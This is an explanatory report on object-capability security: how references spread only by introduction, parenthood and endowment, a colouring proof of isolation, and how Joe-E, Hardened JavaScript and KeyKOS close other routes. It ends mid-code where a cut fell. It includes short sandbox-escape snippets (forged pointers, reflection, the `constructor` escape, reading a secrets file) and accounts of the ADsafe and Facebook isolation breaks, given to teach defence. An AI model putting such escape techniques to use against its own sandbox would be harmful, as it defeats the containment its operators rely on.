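# How a capability can be acquired: introduction, parenthood and endowment, and why there should be no other route

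## Capabilities, references and the rule about how they spread

Object-capability security is an approach to access control, the part of a computer system that determines which programs may do what to which files, devices and other programs. In an object-capability system, a program can act on something only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. It can get a reference in three ways: another program passes it the reference, it creates the thing itself, or it has the reference from the start. The idea dates back to the 1960s, and a fair number of operating systems and programming languages have followed it. Most mainstream ones do not, and the difference affects even ordinary operations such as opening a file.

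### A file name and an open file

When a user picks a document from an "open file" dialog, an ordinary operating system gives the word processor the document's path name, which is a string of characters. The word processor sends the string back with a request to open the file, and the operating system checks whether the user has the right to open it. It doesn't check whether the user picked that file, so the word processor could send the path name of any other file the user may open and the request would still succeed. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, works through this case with Microsoft Word and concludes that a program can do whatever the person who started it can do, including encrypting all their files and demanding a ransom.

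The essay then changes the example so that the word processor starts with no access to any file or to the network. The dialog, which usually belongs to the operating system anyway, opens the document itself and passes the word processor a handle to the open file. The user clicks on the same things as before, but a malicious word processor could now ruin only that document.

Unix has long supported both styles. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two commands that each copy one file into another. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes `cp` two strings, and `cp` opens the files they name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers standing for open files in a table that the operating system keeps for each running program. `cp` needs the power to open any file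 the user might name, while `cat` could do the same job with no access to the file system beyond the two descriptors. In practice, Unix runs both commands with all of the user's powers, which is far more than `cat` needs.

The operating system checks `cp`'s requests against access control lists, which record who may do what with each resource. When a program names a file, the system looks up the user the program is running for in that file's list. Authority that a program can use just by naming a resource, without having been given a reference to it, is called ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right person. A program that opens a Unix file presents no credential with its request, so it cannot indicate which of its rights it means to use.

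### The confused deputy

A program with too much power is an obvious danger if its author is malicious or its code has a bug. A less obvious danger arises when the program is honest and each of its powers has a purpose. The standard example is a "nearly true" story that Hardy published in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*.

Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept its compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also modified the compiler to record which language features people used in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To make that possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination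 for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject output to other directories, but users had good reasons to send it there. It could reject output to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could reject output to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until the staff added the license.

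Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or state whether it was acting on its own license or on the user's rights. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and there were also permissions for things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He attributes the accident to the compiler having power from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He calls such a program a confused deputy, because someone can get it to use its own power on a target that person has no power over. In a capability system, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT, with no license for the rest of the directory, and would use that reference to write the statistics. The user would supply a reference to the output file instead of its name. This prevents the accident because a reference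 both names a thing and permits its use. A user with no right to write to BILL has no reference for writing to it, and so cannot direct the compiler to write there.

Unix programmers can already arrange this by hand. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides that borrows Hardy's title, describes a small launcher program that opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler. Miller and colleagues argue that when naming and permission are inseparable, nobody can trick a program by naming something they may not touch. Such tricks are common, and Habitat Chronicles describes clickjacking, cross-site request forgery and many injection attacks on websites as arguably the same flaw. Miller and colleagues grant, however, that no security model stops people from writing bad programs, and that a program which receives several references still has to keep track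 of what each one is for.

### Objects, references and the graph they form

An object here is any unit of computation that can hold references and receive messages. Processes, software tools, AI agents and individual instances of a class in a running program are all objects. So is a file, which accepts the messages "read" and "write". A reference is an unforgeable pointer that names an object and permits its use. "Unforgeable" means that no program can make a working reference out of a number or a string. C++ pointers are forgeable, because a programmer can convert any integer into one.

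A capability is a reference to anything other than plain, unchangeable data. Data is excluded because nobody can limit who has it. In *Robust Composition*, the doctoral thesis that gives the fullest statement of the model, Miller (2006) remarks that a program that can work out an integer has it, whether the integer is 7 or somebody's private key. Capabilities control what a program can act on, but they don't protect a secret that the program can guess or compute.

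References have no built-in access levels such as "read only". To give read-only access to a file, someone makes a second object that passes on read requests and refuses write requests, then gives out a reference to that object. Because the object is an ordinary program, it can enforce any restriction a programmer can code.

In the reference graph of a system at a given moment, every object is a point, and every reference is an arrow from the object that holds it to the object it names. With an access control list, by contrast, Miller and colleagues observe that the arrows run from the resource to the users on its list, so a program needs a separate, shared set of names to say which resource it wants. File names are such a set, and the Tymshare user exploited them.

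### Permission and authority

The arrows in the graph show permission, which is what an object may do directly with the references it holds. They do not by themselves show authority, which is every effect an object can cause, directly or through other objects that act on its requests.

The usual illustration is `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file of user accounts. An ordinary user has no permission to change the file but does have permission to run the `passwd` command, which can change it and will replace the user's own password on request. So the user has authority to change one password. Habitat Chronicles points out that the command also has permission to delete the whole file, but its programmers gave users no way to request that, so the user has no authority to do it. Miller uses the same file in a more worrying example, in which one program may write to the file, a second may only send messages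 to the first, and the first writes whatever text the second sends. The second program can therefore put any text in the file without having any permission for it.

Checking permission only requires looking at the graph. Working out authority also requires some knowledge of how the programs in between behave, and Miller considers the exact answer intractable for arbitrary programs. An auditor who reads only the list of permissions will therefore miss some, and possibly most, of what a program can do.

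### The rule and its history

An object can acquire a reference in only three ways. In introduction, another object that already holds references to both the recipient and the target passes on the reference to the target in a message. In parenthood, the object creates the target. In endowment, the object has the reference from its first moment. Miller summarizes this rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Miller lists the references that exist when the system starts separately, as "initial conditions", but this report counts them as endowment by the system itself.

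The rule above came about forty years after the first design. Miller and Shapiro trace the model to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who described the core of an operating system for many simultaneous users. Every computation in their design runs with a list of capabilities and can access only what is on the list. Dennis and Van Horn described the operations that let a program add to its list or start another computation with a list of its own, but they did not state a general law about the resulting graph.

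Butler Lampson's *Protection*, from 1971, supplied the picture that most people learned instead. It is a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource, and each cell shows what that program or user may do with that resource. An access control list is a column of the table, and a list of capabilities is a row. Miller and colleagues argue that the table is a snapshot, and that two systems with identical snapshots can differ completely in how the cells may change, so the two kinds of list are more than the same information in a different order. Lampson did propose rules for changing the cells, but teachers passed on only the table. According to Miller, Lampson's account of capabilities also left out the requirement that an object must be able to reach the receiver in order to give it anything. Miller says that some real systems lacked this requirement too, and names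 Cal-TSS, an early capability operating system, as one. He and his colleagues had earlier listed Cal-TSS among the systems that met the requirement, which suggests that even specialists found the point hard to keep track of.

The requirement does appear clearly in work that was not about security. In *Laws for Communicating Parallel Processes*, Hewitt and Baker (1977) set out to describe computation spread over many machines with no global state and no central clock. Their units of computation, called actors, affect each other only by messages. Under the heading of locality, they state that an actor can send a message only to an actor whose name it knows, that it can know a name only from its creation or from a message, and that it cannot pass on a name it does not know. They offer these as claims about what is physically possible, open to refutation like any law in physics. *Actors and Continuous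 Functionals* (Hewitt and Baker, 1978) gives more precise versions.

Miller describes his rules as essentially a restatement of those locality laws. He thinks the builders of capability systems overlooked the laws because they came bundled with the many other parts of actor theory. He restated them in two steps. In 2003 he and Shapiro set out the objects, the references and the slogan about connectivity, and named message passing and object creation as the events that change the graph. In his 2006 thesis he listed the routes one by one and argued that there are no others.

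### Why the giver must be able to reach the receiver

Lampson's omission can look like a technicality. Suppose, though, that a company runs a bookkeeping program which holds a reference to the customer records, and on the same machine a free game of unknown origin. If capabilities work like door keys, which people can copy and give to anyone, then the company has to trust the bookkeeping program never to give the game a copy. It has to trust every other program that ever receives one in the same way. If passing a reference requires a reference to the receiver, the company has another option: it can set the machine up so that no chain of references joins the two programs. (It is not quite enough to keep the bookkeeping program from holding a reference to the game. If the game held a reference to the bookkeeping program, it could send along a reference to itself.)

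In 1973 Lampson named this the confinement problem: how to let a program work with something private while being sure that the program cannot pass it on. For decades researchers wrote that capabilities could not solve it. Miller and colleagues quote Paul Karger's 1988 thesis on their "fundamental inability" to do so, and a 2001 formal comparison by Chander, Dean and Mitchell that models the passing of capabilities as unrestricted. Both claims are true of door keys but not of a system with the missing requirement. Karger reported in the same thesis that KeyKOS, a commercial capability system of the 1980s, did confine programs.

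Miller and colleagues quote a more accurate version of the objection from a 1997 paper on Java. In it, Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten wrote that two programs that can send each other references can share everything they hold without the system being able to control it, so one has to trust all code that ever receives a capability. The reply is that the system's owner decides whether the two programs can send each other references. This reply works well for the bookkeeping program and the game, which have no need to communicate. It is much weaker for two programs that have to work together, because a channel that carries the references they need for the job will also carry any other reference its sender holds.

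## How each of the three routes works, and what follows if there is no fourth

A reference graph gains arrows only when an object sends a message or creates another object. Creation accounts for two of the three routes because it can add arrows from the creator to the new object and from the new object to objects the creator already has references to. In the table below, A is the object that acts, B and C already exist, and N is new.

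| Route | What must be true beforehand | Whose code decides | Arrow added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A holds references to B and C | A's | B → C |
| Parenthood | A exists and N does not | A's | A → N |
| Endowment | A is creating N and holds a reference to C | A's | N → C, for each C that A chooses |

In all three cases, A's code determines who gets a reference. B cannot take a reference that A holds, and C cannot control who gets a reference to it. Habitat Chronicles points out that this depends on encapsulation, which means that no object can read the references stored inside another. Without encapsulation, B could copy A's references without A sending them.

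An object can also drop a reference or move it from one of its variables to another. Miller notes that neither operation can give an object a reference it lacked. No rule lets A take back a reference it has given to B. If A's programmer wants to withdraw B's access to C later, A has to withhold its direct reference to C and instead send B a reference to an intermediary that A can switch off.

### Introduction, including by return value

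When A introduces B to C, A sends B a message containing a copy of its reference to C and keeps the original. In Miller's model, an object's code can use the references in the message it is handling and those in its stored state, so B keeps the copy after handling the message only if its code stores it. Other objects can't see whether it did, so anyone assessing the system has to assume it did.

The rule is harder to recognize when a program gets a reference as a return value. Suppose a program holds a reference to a folder, asks it for the file "notes", and gets back a reference to that file. It looks as though the program fetched the reference for itself, but Habitat Chronicles counts this as a transfer like any other, and Miller and Shapiro treat a call and its return as two messages. The folder can only send the second message if it has a reference to somewhere to send it. Miller's thesis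 fills this in with a continuation, a small object that the caller creates to receive the answer. If A calls B and gets back a reference to C, the steps are:

1. A creates a continuation K, which is in effect a part of A with a reference of its own (parenthood, A → K).
2. A sends B the question together with the reference to K (introduction, B → K).
3. B sends K the answer, which contains the reference to C (introduction, K → C). Because K is a part of A, A now has C.

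In step 3, B is the introducer. It held references to K and C, and its code sent one to the other, which satisfied the precondition in the table. A made this possible by supplying K, but B's code still determined what to send back.

It follows that a reference to B may be worth as much as everything B's code is willing to return. Yahoo's ADsafe, a system for running third-party advertisements safely inside a web page, had a flaw of this kind. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, describe a library function, available to every advertisement, that returned an object through which the advertisement could read elements of the page directly. Each element has a property called `ownerDocument`, which leads to the whole page. The advertisement needed no forged pointer and no fourth route to get there, since careless library code handed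 it everything through return values. (ADsafe's developer fixed the problem promptly.)

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) observes that an AI agent's list of tools can stay the same while a call to one of them creates a new credential, account or running machine. In object-capability terms, the tool gets a reference to the new resource by parenthood. If the tool returns that reference, the agent gets it by introduction, and the agent's original list of tools no longer covers everything it holds.

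### Parenthood and endowment

When A creates N, A holds the only reference to it. Every later reference to N has to come from A, from N itself, or from another object that got one from them.

Programmers can use this to keep things private without writing access checks. Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely*, which describes a current object-capability system named Goblins, gives the example of a "greeter" object that produces greetings and counts them. When a program creates a greeter, the greeter creates a "cell", a small object that stores the count and accepts the messages "get" and "set". Anyone with a reference to the greeter can request a greeting or the current count. They can't reset the count, because that takes a reference to the cell, which the greeter's code never gives out.

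In endowment, the creator chooses which of its own references, if any, the new object starts with. In most languages the creator passes them as arguments to a constructor, the code that sets up a new object. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) draws the graph for a short program in which object A receives a reference to B in its constructor and then creates D. A's arrows to B and D look the same, although A got the first reference by endowment and the second by parenthood.

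A new object's endowment cannot exceed what its creator holds. Goblins departs from this slightly, because the system also gives each new object a capability named `bcom` (pronounced "become"), which the object can use to replace its own behaviour. The argument still holds, since `bcom` affects only the object that receives it.

So far the creator's own program has contained the new object's code, but code often comes from somewhere else, as when a user installs a plug-in. Miller's model then uses a loader, an object that takes code and a set of references and returns a new object that runs the code with those references. He requires what he calls loader isolation, which applies the same two rules to new code: the caller gets the only reference to the new object, and the new object starts with only the supplied references. The caller can then run unexamined code and keep anything away from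 that code by leaving the reference to it out of the set.

Habitat Chronicles says that endowment is "in one sense" just creation followed by transfer, since A could create N with nothing and then send it whatever it needs. It gives two reasons for treating endowment separately. First, some objects never change after their creation. Such an object can't store a reference that arrives later, so it must have any reference it holds from the start. Second, the chain of transfers has to begin somewhere. Every transfer needs a giver who already holds the reference, and no object inside the system created the disk or the network card, so somebody must have had a reference to them without creating them or receiving a message.

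Miller considers an apparent counterexample, the language Smalltalk, in which programs create objects empty and then send them a message that sets them up. Anyone who holds a reference to the object can send that message again. Suppose a program creates an object that edits files and then sends it a reference to the tool it should write with. Any other program that can send messages to the editor could later give it a different tool, perhaps one that copies every edit to a stranger. To prevent this, the programmer has to make every such object reject a second setup message. Each object then behaves exactly as if it had been created with its references, which is endowment.

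### Why some lists have four routes

Miller's thesis lists four routes because it treats initial conditions, the references present at the first instant, as a separate route. Habitat Chronicles lists three because it counts those references as endowments from the system itself. Miller's slides *From E To ECMAScript And Back Again* give a line of JavaScript for each of the other three routes but only "At t0:" for initial conditions, which have no code because no program performs that step.

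Maffeis and colleagues divide the routes differently, into initial authority, authority received through interaction, and authority over newly created resources. All of these lists cover the same arrows. Miller's has an advantage for analysis because the analyst can choose any moment as the first instant. If they start with a system that has been running for a year, every reference already in it is an initial condition, and they don't need to know how any of them arose. The other routes then cover every way a reference can be acquired afterwards.

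### A running example

Suppose somebody sets up a small system to fix bugs in a software project. A program called the Host starts with references to three tools: a Test tool that runs the project's tests, a Writer that changes the project's files, and a Mailer that sends email. The tools act on things outside the graph, such as the disk and the mail server. To keep the example small, they hold no references themselves. The graph starts with four objects and three references.

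The Host creates an Orchestrator, which plans the repairs and divides up the work. The Orchestrator could be an AI agent or an ordinary program. The Host endows it with the Test tool and the Writer but not the Mailer, since fixing bugs doesn't require sending email. This adds one object and three references.

The Orchestrator then creates two helpers. The Runner, which runs tests, gets the Test tool, and the Patcher, which edits files, gets the Writer. Each helper adds one object and two references, so the finished system has seven objects and ten references.

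| | Reference | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Host → Test tool | endowment, by the system |
| 2 | Host → Writer | endowment, by the system |
| 3 | Host → Mailer | endowment, by the system |
| 4 | Host → Orchestrator | parenthood |
| 5 | Orchestrator → Test tool | endowment, by the Host |
| 6 | Orchestrator → Writer | endowment, by the Host |
| 7 | Orchestrator → Runner | parenthood |
| 8 | Runner → Test tool | endowment, by the Orchestrator |
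| 9 | Orchestrator → Patcher | parenthood |
| 10 | Patcher → Writer | endowment, by the Orchestrator |

None of the ten references comes from an introduction, because the objects have just been created and have not yet sent each other any messages. Once they start work, every call will briefly add arrows to and from a continuation, which the table leaves out. There may also be lasting introductions. For example, if the Patcher needs to check its edits, the Orchestrator can send it a reference to the Test tool. The Orchestrator could not send the Patcher a reference to the Mailer, because the Orchestrator doesn't have one.

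Giving the two tools to different helpers initially prevents either helper from both editing files and running tests. The rules do not preserve this separation, because they apply to each new arrow individually. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* discusses a similar policy, under which someone may hold a capability to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. A system that checks each capability on its own will approve the forbidden pair. In the running example, the separation lasts only as long as the Orchestrator's code does not make the introduction that would end it.

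### Why unconnected parts stay unconnected

Miller's slogan "only connectivity begets connectivity" means that under these rules, two parts of the graph with no arrow between them can never become connected. Two objects are in the same part if you can get from one to the other by following arrows in either direction. We ignore direction because an object can send a reference to itself along any arrow it has.

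The graph has to exclude plain, unchangeable data, because otherwise a number such as 7 would connect every program that uses it. Excluding this data is safe because no program can change it, and so no program can use it to pass something to another.

The proof is by induction on the events that change the graph. At a chosen starting moment, each connected part of the graph gets a different colour. Each object created later gets its creator's colour, and colours never change. The colour of object X is written c(X). The proof must show that every arrow, at every later time, joins two objects of the same colour.

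This is true at the start because of how we chose the colours and because any two objects joined by an arrow are in the same part. Now suppose it is true after some number of events, and consider the next event.

- In an introduction, A holds references to B and C, so c(A) = c(B) and c(A) = c(C). The new arrow from B to C therefore joins objects of the same colour.
- In parenthood, the new arrow runs from A to N, and c(N) = c(A) because N takes its creator's colour.
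- In endowment, the new arrow runs from N to some C that A holds. Then c(N) = c(A) = c(C).
- If an object drops a reference, or sends a message with nothing but data in it, no arrow appears.

So the statement is still true after the next event, and by induction it is always true. Objects that started with different colours never become connected, and neither do any objects they create.

The proof uses colours instead of working out the connected parts again after each event because parts can split when objects drop references, and a message may take time to arrive. For example, A might send B a reference to C and then drop its own reference to B before B receives the message. A and B may then no longer be connected, but they and C still have the same colour, so the proof holds.

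The first case uses both halves of the precondition for introduction. If A could send a reference it did not hold, c(B) could be any colour, and the proof would fail at that line. Cal-TSS did not require a sender to hold the reference it sends.

The result is also of interest outside security. Miller mentions that garbage collection relies on the same sort of reasoning. A garbage collector reclaims the memory of objects that the running program can no longer reach, which is safe only if the program can never reach them again. Anyone who writes Java or JavaScript therefore depends on a version of this result.

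The proof covers only references within one system, so two programs in different parts can still exchange data through a server outside it if each has its own network connection. A more serious limit is that the proof establishes nothing about two objects in the same part. All seven objects in the running example are connected, so the proof alone rules out nothing there.

It becomes more useful when only a few objects join two parts. Miller observes that two such parts can become further connected only through the decisions of the objects that bridge them. Removing the Host from the example leaves the Mailer with no arrows. So if the Patcher ever gets a reference to the Mailer, that must be partly because the Host's code sent something it could have withheld.

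Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, think that most earlier work relied too heavily on rules of this kind. In their example, a web page is meant to let an advertisement change only its own corner of the page. The page gives the advertisement a reference to a wrapper around one element. The wrapper passes on requests about that element and anything inside it, but returns an error if the advertisement asks for the element's parent. Arrows lead from the advertisement to the wrapper, then to the element, and on to the rest of the page, so an analyst who looks only at the graph has to conclude that the advertisement might reach the whole page. The wrapper's behavior prevents this, and Devriese and colleagues develop a method for proving such restrictions.

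They are right that the graph gives only a cautious upper limit, and wrappers like this one are among the main reasons for using capabilities at all. But their proof requires knowing the wrapper's code. The colouring proof holds even if all the objects in the system are malicious and cooperate with one another, so it is the natural one to use when nobody knows what the programs will do.

### What one exception does to the proof

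Suppose that, at the company that keeps its bookkeeping program unconnected to the free game, a plug-in that prints invoices also has a reference to the customer records. Suppose too that the system makes one exception to the rules by keeping a public noticeboard, where any object can store a reference under a name and any object can fetch it, without having been given a reference to the noticeboard.

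The plug-in stores its reference to the customer records under the name "x", and the game fetches it. The game now has an arrow to the records, although the two started out with different colours. The bookkeeping program never used the noticeboard, and its code might have passed a line-by-line review, but this doesn't protect the records. The game can then pass the reference to any object it can reach, through introductions that follow the rules. Removing the noticeboard at that stage would not undo any of this.

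The damage spreads like this because the proof is by induction. To show that an introduction adds no arrow between colours, the proof assumes that no such arrow exists anywhere yet, including among objects unrelated to the exception. Once such an arrow may exist, the proof can no longer use that assumption for any later event in the affected parts.

The proof fails even if nobody uses the noticeboard, because it has to cover everything the programs could do. With the noticeboard in place, we can conclude only that the game will not get the records unless some object posts them. To rule that out, we would have to inspect every program that holds a reference to the records or might get one later. The proof was valuable because it made that inspection unnecessary.

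One can also draw the noticeboard as an object, with an arrow to it from every object that can use it, instead of treating it as an exception to the rules. Miller does the same with variables that many objects share. All the events then follow the three rules and the proof is valid again, but the noticeboard connects everything to everything, so no separate parts remain for the proof to cover.

Facebook unintentionally had a noticeboard of this sort around 2010. It let outside developers write small applications that ran inside its pages, using a restricted version of JavaScript meant to keep each application away from the rest of the page. But nearly every JavaScript object inherits the same copy of a built-in function called `toString`. The function looks harmless, but unlike a number it can be changed, because programs can add properties to it. Maffeis and colleagues showed that one application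 could attach a message to the shared `toString` and another could read it there, so the two could exchange data or code without Facebook's software detecting it.

In that case both applications were written to communicate. The researchers then used the same weakness against code that was not cooperating. Their application replaced a different shared function, one that Facebook's own page code called whenever certain messages arrived from the server. The next time one arrived, the page code called the replacement and passed it an object from which the application could get a reference to `window`, which controls the entire page. Facebook's code had only called what should have been a standard function. Facebook was still working on a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

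Not every exception has such consequences. E, the programming language from Miller's thesis, gives every newly loaded program a few things, including the values `true` and `false`, even if the loader's caller didn't include them. Miller says that this violates his model and should be fixed, but calls it "mostly harmless" because these values give a program no power to affect anything. In terms of the proof, an exception is harmless if it can never add an arrow between two colours, directly or through something that objects of both colours can change. A designer who wants to keep an exception has to show this for every object that could ever use it.

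## Closing the other routes on a single machine

The colouring proof holds only if references spread solely by introduction, parenthood and endowment. Most platforms need work before that is true. Van Cutsem's 2026 lecture *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps* describes a program that lends a message log to two modules written by strangers, and lists five assumptions that must hold for the modules to get only the log. JavaScript satisfies two of them, since programs can't make up references and functions can hide references in local variables. The builder has to arrange the other three: no changeable global variables, no way to tamper with the functions of a shared object, and no powerful objects that a module can reach when it starts.

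A log is a good test case because its owner wants to let other programs add entries but not remove any. Here is one in JavaScript. The library function `harden` makes an object and everything reachable through its properties unchangeable.

```js
function makeLog() {
  const entries = [];
  return harden({
    write(text) { entries.push(text); },
    read() { return [...entries]; }
  });
}
```

A builder has to check six ways around code like this.

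### Forged pointers

In C++, a program that never received a reference to the log can guess where the log is in memory:

```cpp
Log* log = reinterpret_cast<Log*>(0x5581a0);
log->write("nothing happened today");
```

If the guess is right, the program has a working reference. Java and JavaScript close this route by having no operation that turns a number into a reference. But a Java class can declare a `native` method, whose body is machine code that can do anything to memory. Joe-E, a subset of Java for object-capability programming, bans such declarations. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, point out that without the ban a reviewer can't conclude anything about a class from reading it, since a native method anywhere in the program could break its rules.

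An operating system can't rely on the language, because it has to run any machine code it gets. Instead, the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps each program's references in a table, and the program names them by slot number, as Unix does with file descriptors. A program can make up the number 5, but it will only get whatever is already in its own slot 5.

### Reading another object's private state

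JavaScript programmers often store private data in a property whose name ends in an underscore, such as `entries_`. The underscore is only a request to other programmers. Anyone with a reference to a log written that way can erase it:

```js
log.entries_.length = 0;
```

`entries` is a local variable in `makeLog`, so no code outside the function can refer to it. Java's `private` keyword serves the same purpose, and operating systems give each process its own memory.

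Privacy also has to hold when an object is only partly constructed or is about to be reclaimed. Mettler and colleagues describe a class whose constructor rejects even numbers. An attacker writes a subclass that passes 0 to the constructor, which throws an exception, so no usable object should result. But Java lets a class define a method named `finalize`, which the garbage collector runs before it reclaims an object. The attacker's `finalize` saves a reference to the half-built object, which gives the attacker an instance with the even value 0.

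Joe-E therefore forbids programs from defining `finalize`. It also forbids them from catching errors such as running out of memory, because a caller could otherwise use up the memory on purpose, interrupt an object halfway through an update, and exploit its inconsistent state. The second ban rules out Java's `finally` keyword, which programmers use to close files after a failure, so they have to write a few more lines instead.

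No platform can protect an object from its own code. The `read` function above returns a copy of the entries. If it returned `entries` itself, a reader could erase the log's contents with `log.read().length = 0`. The rules would not prevent this, because returning the private list to a reader is a valid introduction.

### Changeable global variables

In Java, a field marked `static` belongs to the class as a whole, and any code that can name the class can use it.

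```java
class Board { static Object slot; }

Board.slot = records;        // in one program
Object mine = Board.slot;    // in another
```

Static fields that can change are the noticeboard that made the colouring proof fail, so Joe-E requires every static field to be constant and to hold something that cannot change, including everything it refers to. The programmer declares which classes are immutable, and the Joe-E verifier, a tool that checks source code, confirms that every field in them is constant and holds only simple values or other immutable objects. Miller thinks programmers lose little from this rule, because a program that needs shared state can create an ordinary object for it and pass references to that object.

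In JavaScript the shared variables are harder to spot, because they are inside built-in objects. Van Cutsem's example is a module that replaces the function every array uses to add an element:

```js
Array.prototype.push = function (text) {};
```

From then on, every log in the program silently discards its entries. Facebook had the same kind of problem with `toString`. Hardened JavaScript, a secure subset of the language, closes this route with `lockdown`, a function that freezes the built-in objects that all programs share. According to Endo's *SES*, the documentation of one implementation, the builder has to trust any script that runs before `lockdown`.

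Freezing does not close every route. Programs can still add entries to a `Map`, JavaScript's lookup table, after a call to `harden`, so two programs that share one can pass references through it. Each call to `Math.random` changes the generator's hidden state, and Endo treats sharing the generator as equivalent to sharing memory that both programs can read and write. Only numbers could leak this way, so the colouring proof would still hold, but the programs would no longer be isolated from each other.

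### Magic names

Miller calls a name in a program's code a magic name if it leads to a source of authority that the loader's caller did not supply. Two lines are enough for a JavaScript module to read a file of passwords on a server:

```js
import { readFileSync } from "fs";
const stolen = readFileSync("secrets.json", "utf8");
```

In Java, `new File("secrets.json")` does much the same. Joe-E deals with this through a process called taming. Its designers listed the safe classes, constructors and methods in part of the Java library, and the verifier rejects code that mentions anything else in the library.

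Taming takes a lot of care. Java's `File` objects have a method called `getParentFile`, which returns the directory a file is in. A program could call it repeatedly until it reached the root, so a reference to any one file would give it access to the entire file system. There is also a constructor that takes a directory and the name of a file inside it. If the directory is `null`, Java treats the name as a path from the root, and the program can open any file. Joe-E withholds the method and replaces the constructor with a wrapper that checks for `null`. Mettler and colleagues call taming a substantial weakness of their approach, since one wrong entry can undo the guarantee, and they note that a similar list for E contained several mistakes.

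Hardened JavaScript handles magic names with compartments. A compartment is an environment with its own global object, which starts without powerful functions such as `fetch`, the usual way to reach the network. Whoever creates the compartment can add what the code needs. The tool LavaMoat puts each package of a program in its own compartment and generates a policy file listing what each one gets. In Van Cutsem's example, the policy gives a module only the `console`, so its attempt to import `fs` stops with an error. The builder still has to read the generated policy, because a package that was already stealing passwords would appear to need `fs`.

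Compartments have also had a magic-name bug. OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, records that before version 1.12.0 of SES, variables that scripts on the surrounding web page had declared at the top level with `let`, `const` or `class` were visible inside a compartment.

### System calls that act on global names

Checks on source code do nothing about a program that arrives as machine code. On Unix, such a program can ask the kernel directly:

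```c
int f = open("/home/ann/secrets.json", O_RDONLY);
kill(4127, SIGKILL);
```

Both lines rely on ambient authority. The first opens a file by its path name, and the second stops process number 4127.

To close this route, the kernel must not offer such calls. In KeyKOS and its successor EROS, as Miller describes them, a system call can only invoke an object that the program already holds a capability to. A program with an empty capability table therefore cannot affect anything outside itself through system calls.

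### Reflection

Reflection lets a program inspect and manipulate objects in ways their normal interface doesn't offer. Suppose a Java version of the log stores its text in a private field named `content`. Three lines can erase it:

```java
Field f = Log.class.getDeclaredField("content");
f.setAccessible(true);
((StringBuilder) f.get(log)).setLength(0);
```

The second line switches off the protection that `private` is meant to provide. Joe-E withholds that operation and offers a wrapper for safer uses of reflection.

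The equivalent in JavaScript is easy to overlook. Every function has a property called `constructor`, which normally leads to `Function`, and `Function` turns a string into a working program. As Conffab's *Hardened JavaScript*, the transcript of a talk, explains, the new program runs with access to the global scope. So a module that received only the log's `write` function could do this:

```js
log.write.constructor("return globalThis")();
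```

It would get the global object and everything stored there. `lockdown` replaces the `constructor` property with a dummy that can only throw an exception.

### Exceptions that carry references

Joe-E also restricts passing capabilities through exceptions, which follows the rules but surprises programmers. Suppose Alice calls Bob, who calls Chuck and passes him a private capability. Chuck fails and throws an exception that contains the capability. If Bob's code doesn't catch the exception, it reaches Alice, who can take the capability out.

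This is an introduction, because Chuck held the capability and Bob's call left a way for an answer to reach Alice. But a reviewer who reads only Bob's code can't see it. Joe-E requires all exceptions to be immutable, so they can't contain capabilities.

### What loader isolation requires

All these checks apply at once when a system loads a program that nobody has examined. Loader isolation is the rule that new code starts with only the references its loader's caller supplied. A builder needs a way to test whether a real loader follows this rule, including one that passes machine code straight to the processor.

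Miller's test compares the loader with a simple one written as an ordinary object. This simple loader is an interpreter: it reads the new program step by step and carries out each step itself. When it comes to a name, it looks the name up in the supplied set, here called `state`, and nowhere else:

```js
function lookUp(name, state) {
  if (Object.hasOwn(state, name)) return state[name];
  throw Error("no such name: " + name);
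}
```

(The shorter test `name in state` would be a mistake because it would also accept `constructor`, which ordinary JavaScript objects inherit, and so create a magic name.) When the program sends a message to an outside object, the interpreter sends the message for it. Outside objects are just as closed to the interpreter as to any other caller, so the new program can't do anything that the interpreter couldn't do with the supplied references. A faster loader passes the test if its programs can't do more than they could under the interpreter.

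Java does not close all the other routes. A Java programmer can write a class loader that decides what each imported name means, which looks like the `state` above, but the loader can't redefine the names of some system classes that provide authority. In Miller's example, two classes that both import `java.lang.System` can communicate through its variables for standard input and output, even if the loader's author didn't want them to. A research system called the J-Kernel got around this by refusing to load the dangerous classes, but it stopped working when Java 1.2 no longer allowed class loaders to override them. Miller does not criticize Java's designers for this, since they were not trying to build an object-capability language.

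Unix fails too. Its loader is the `exec` system call, and the file descriptors that the new program inherits are a good endowment. But every program, even `cat`, also gets every system call, and through them access to the file system and the network.

KeyKOS and EROS pass because their system calls give access only to what is in the program's own table. The processor must also prevent access by other routes. Miller relates this requirement to a 1974 paper by Popek and Goldberg about which processors can safely run one operating system inside another. Their condition is that the processor must stop and hand control to the kernel whenever an ordinary program tries to use an instruction that can sense or affect anything outside the program. If a processor lets any program read the clock directly, the instruction is a magic name in the hardware, and a kernel can withhold the clock only by inspecting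 or rewriting the program before it runs.

E passes except for the few harmless names mentioned earlier. Hardened JavaScript comes close as well, with a compartment as its loader:

```js
const load = (code, state) =>
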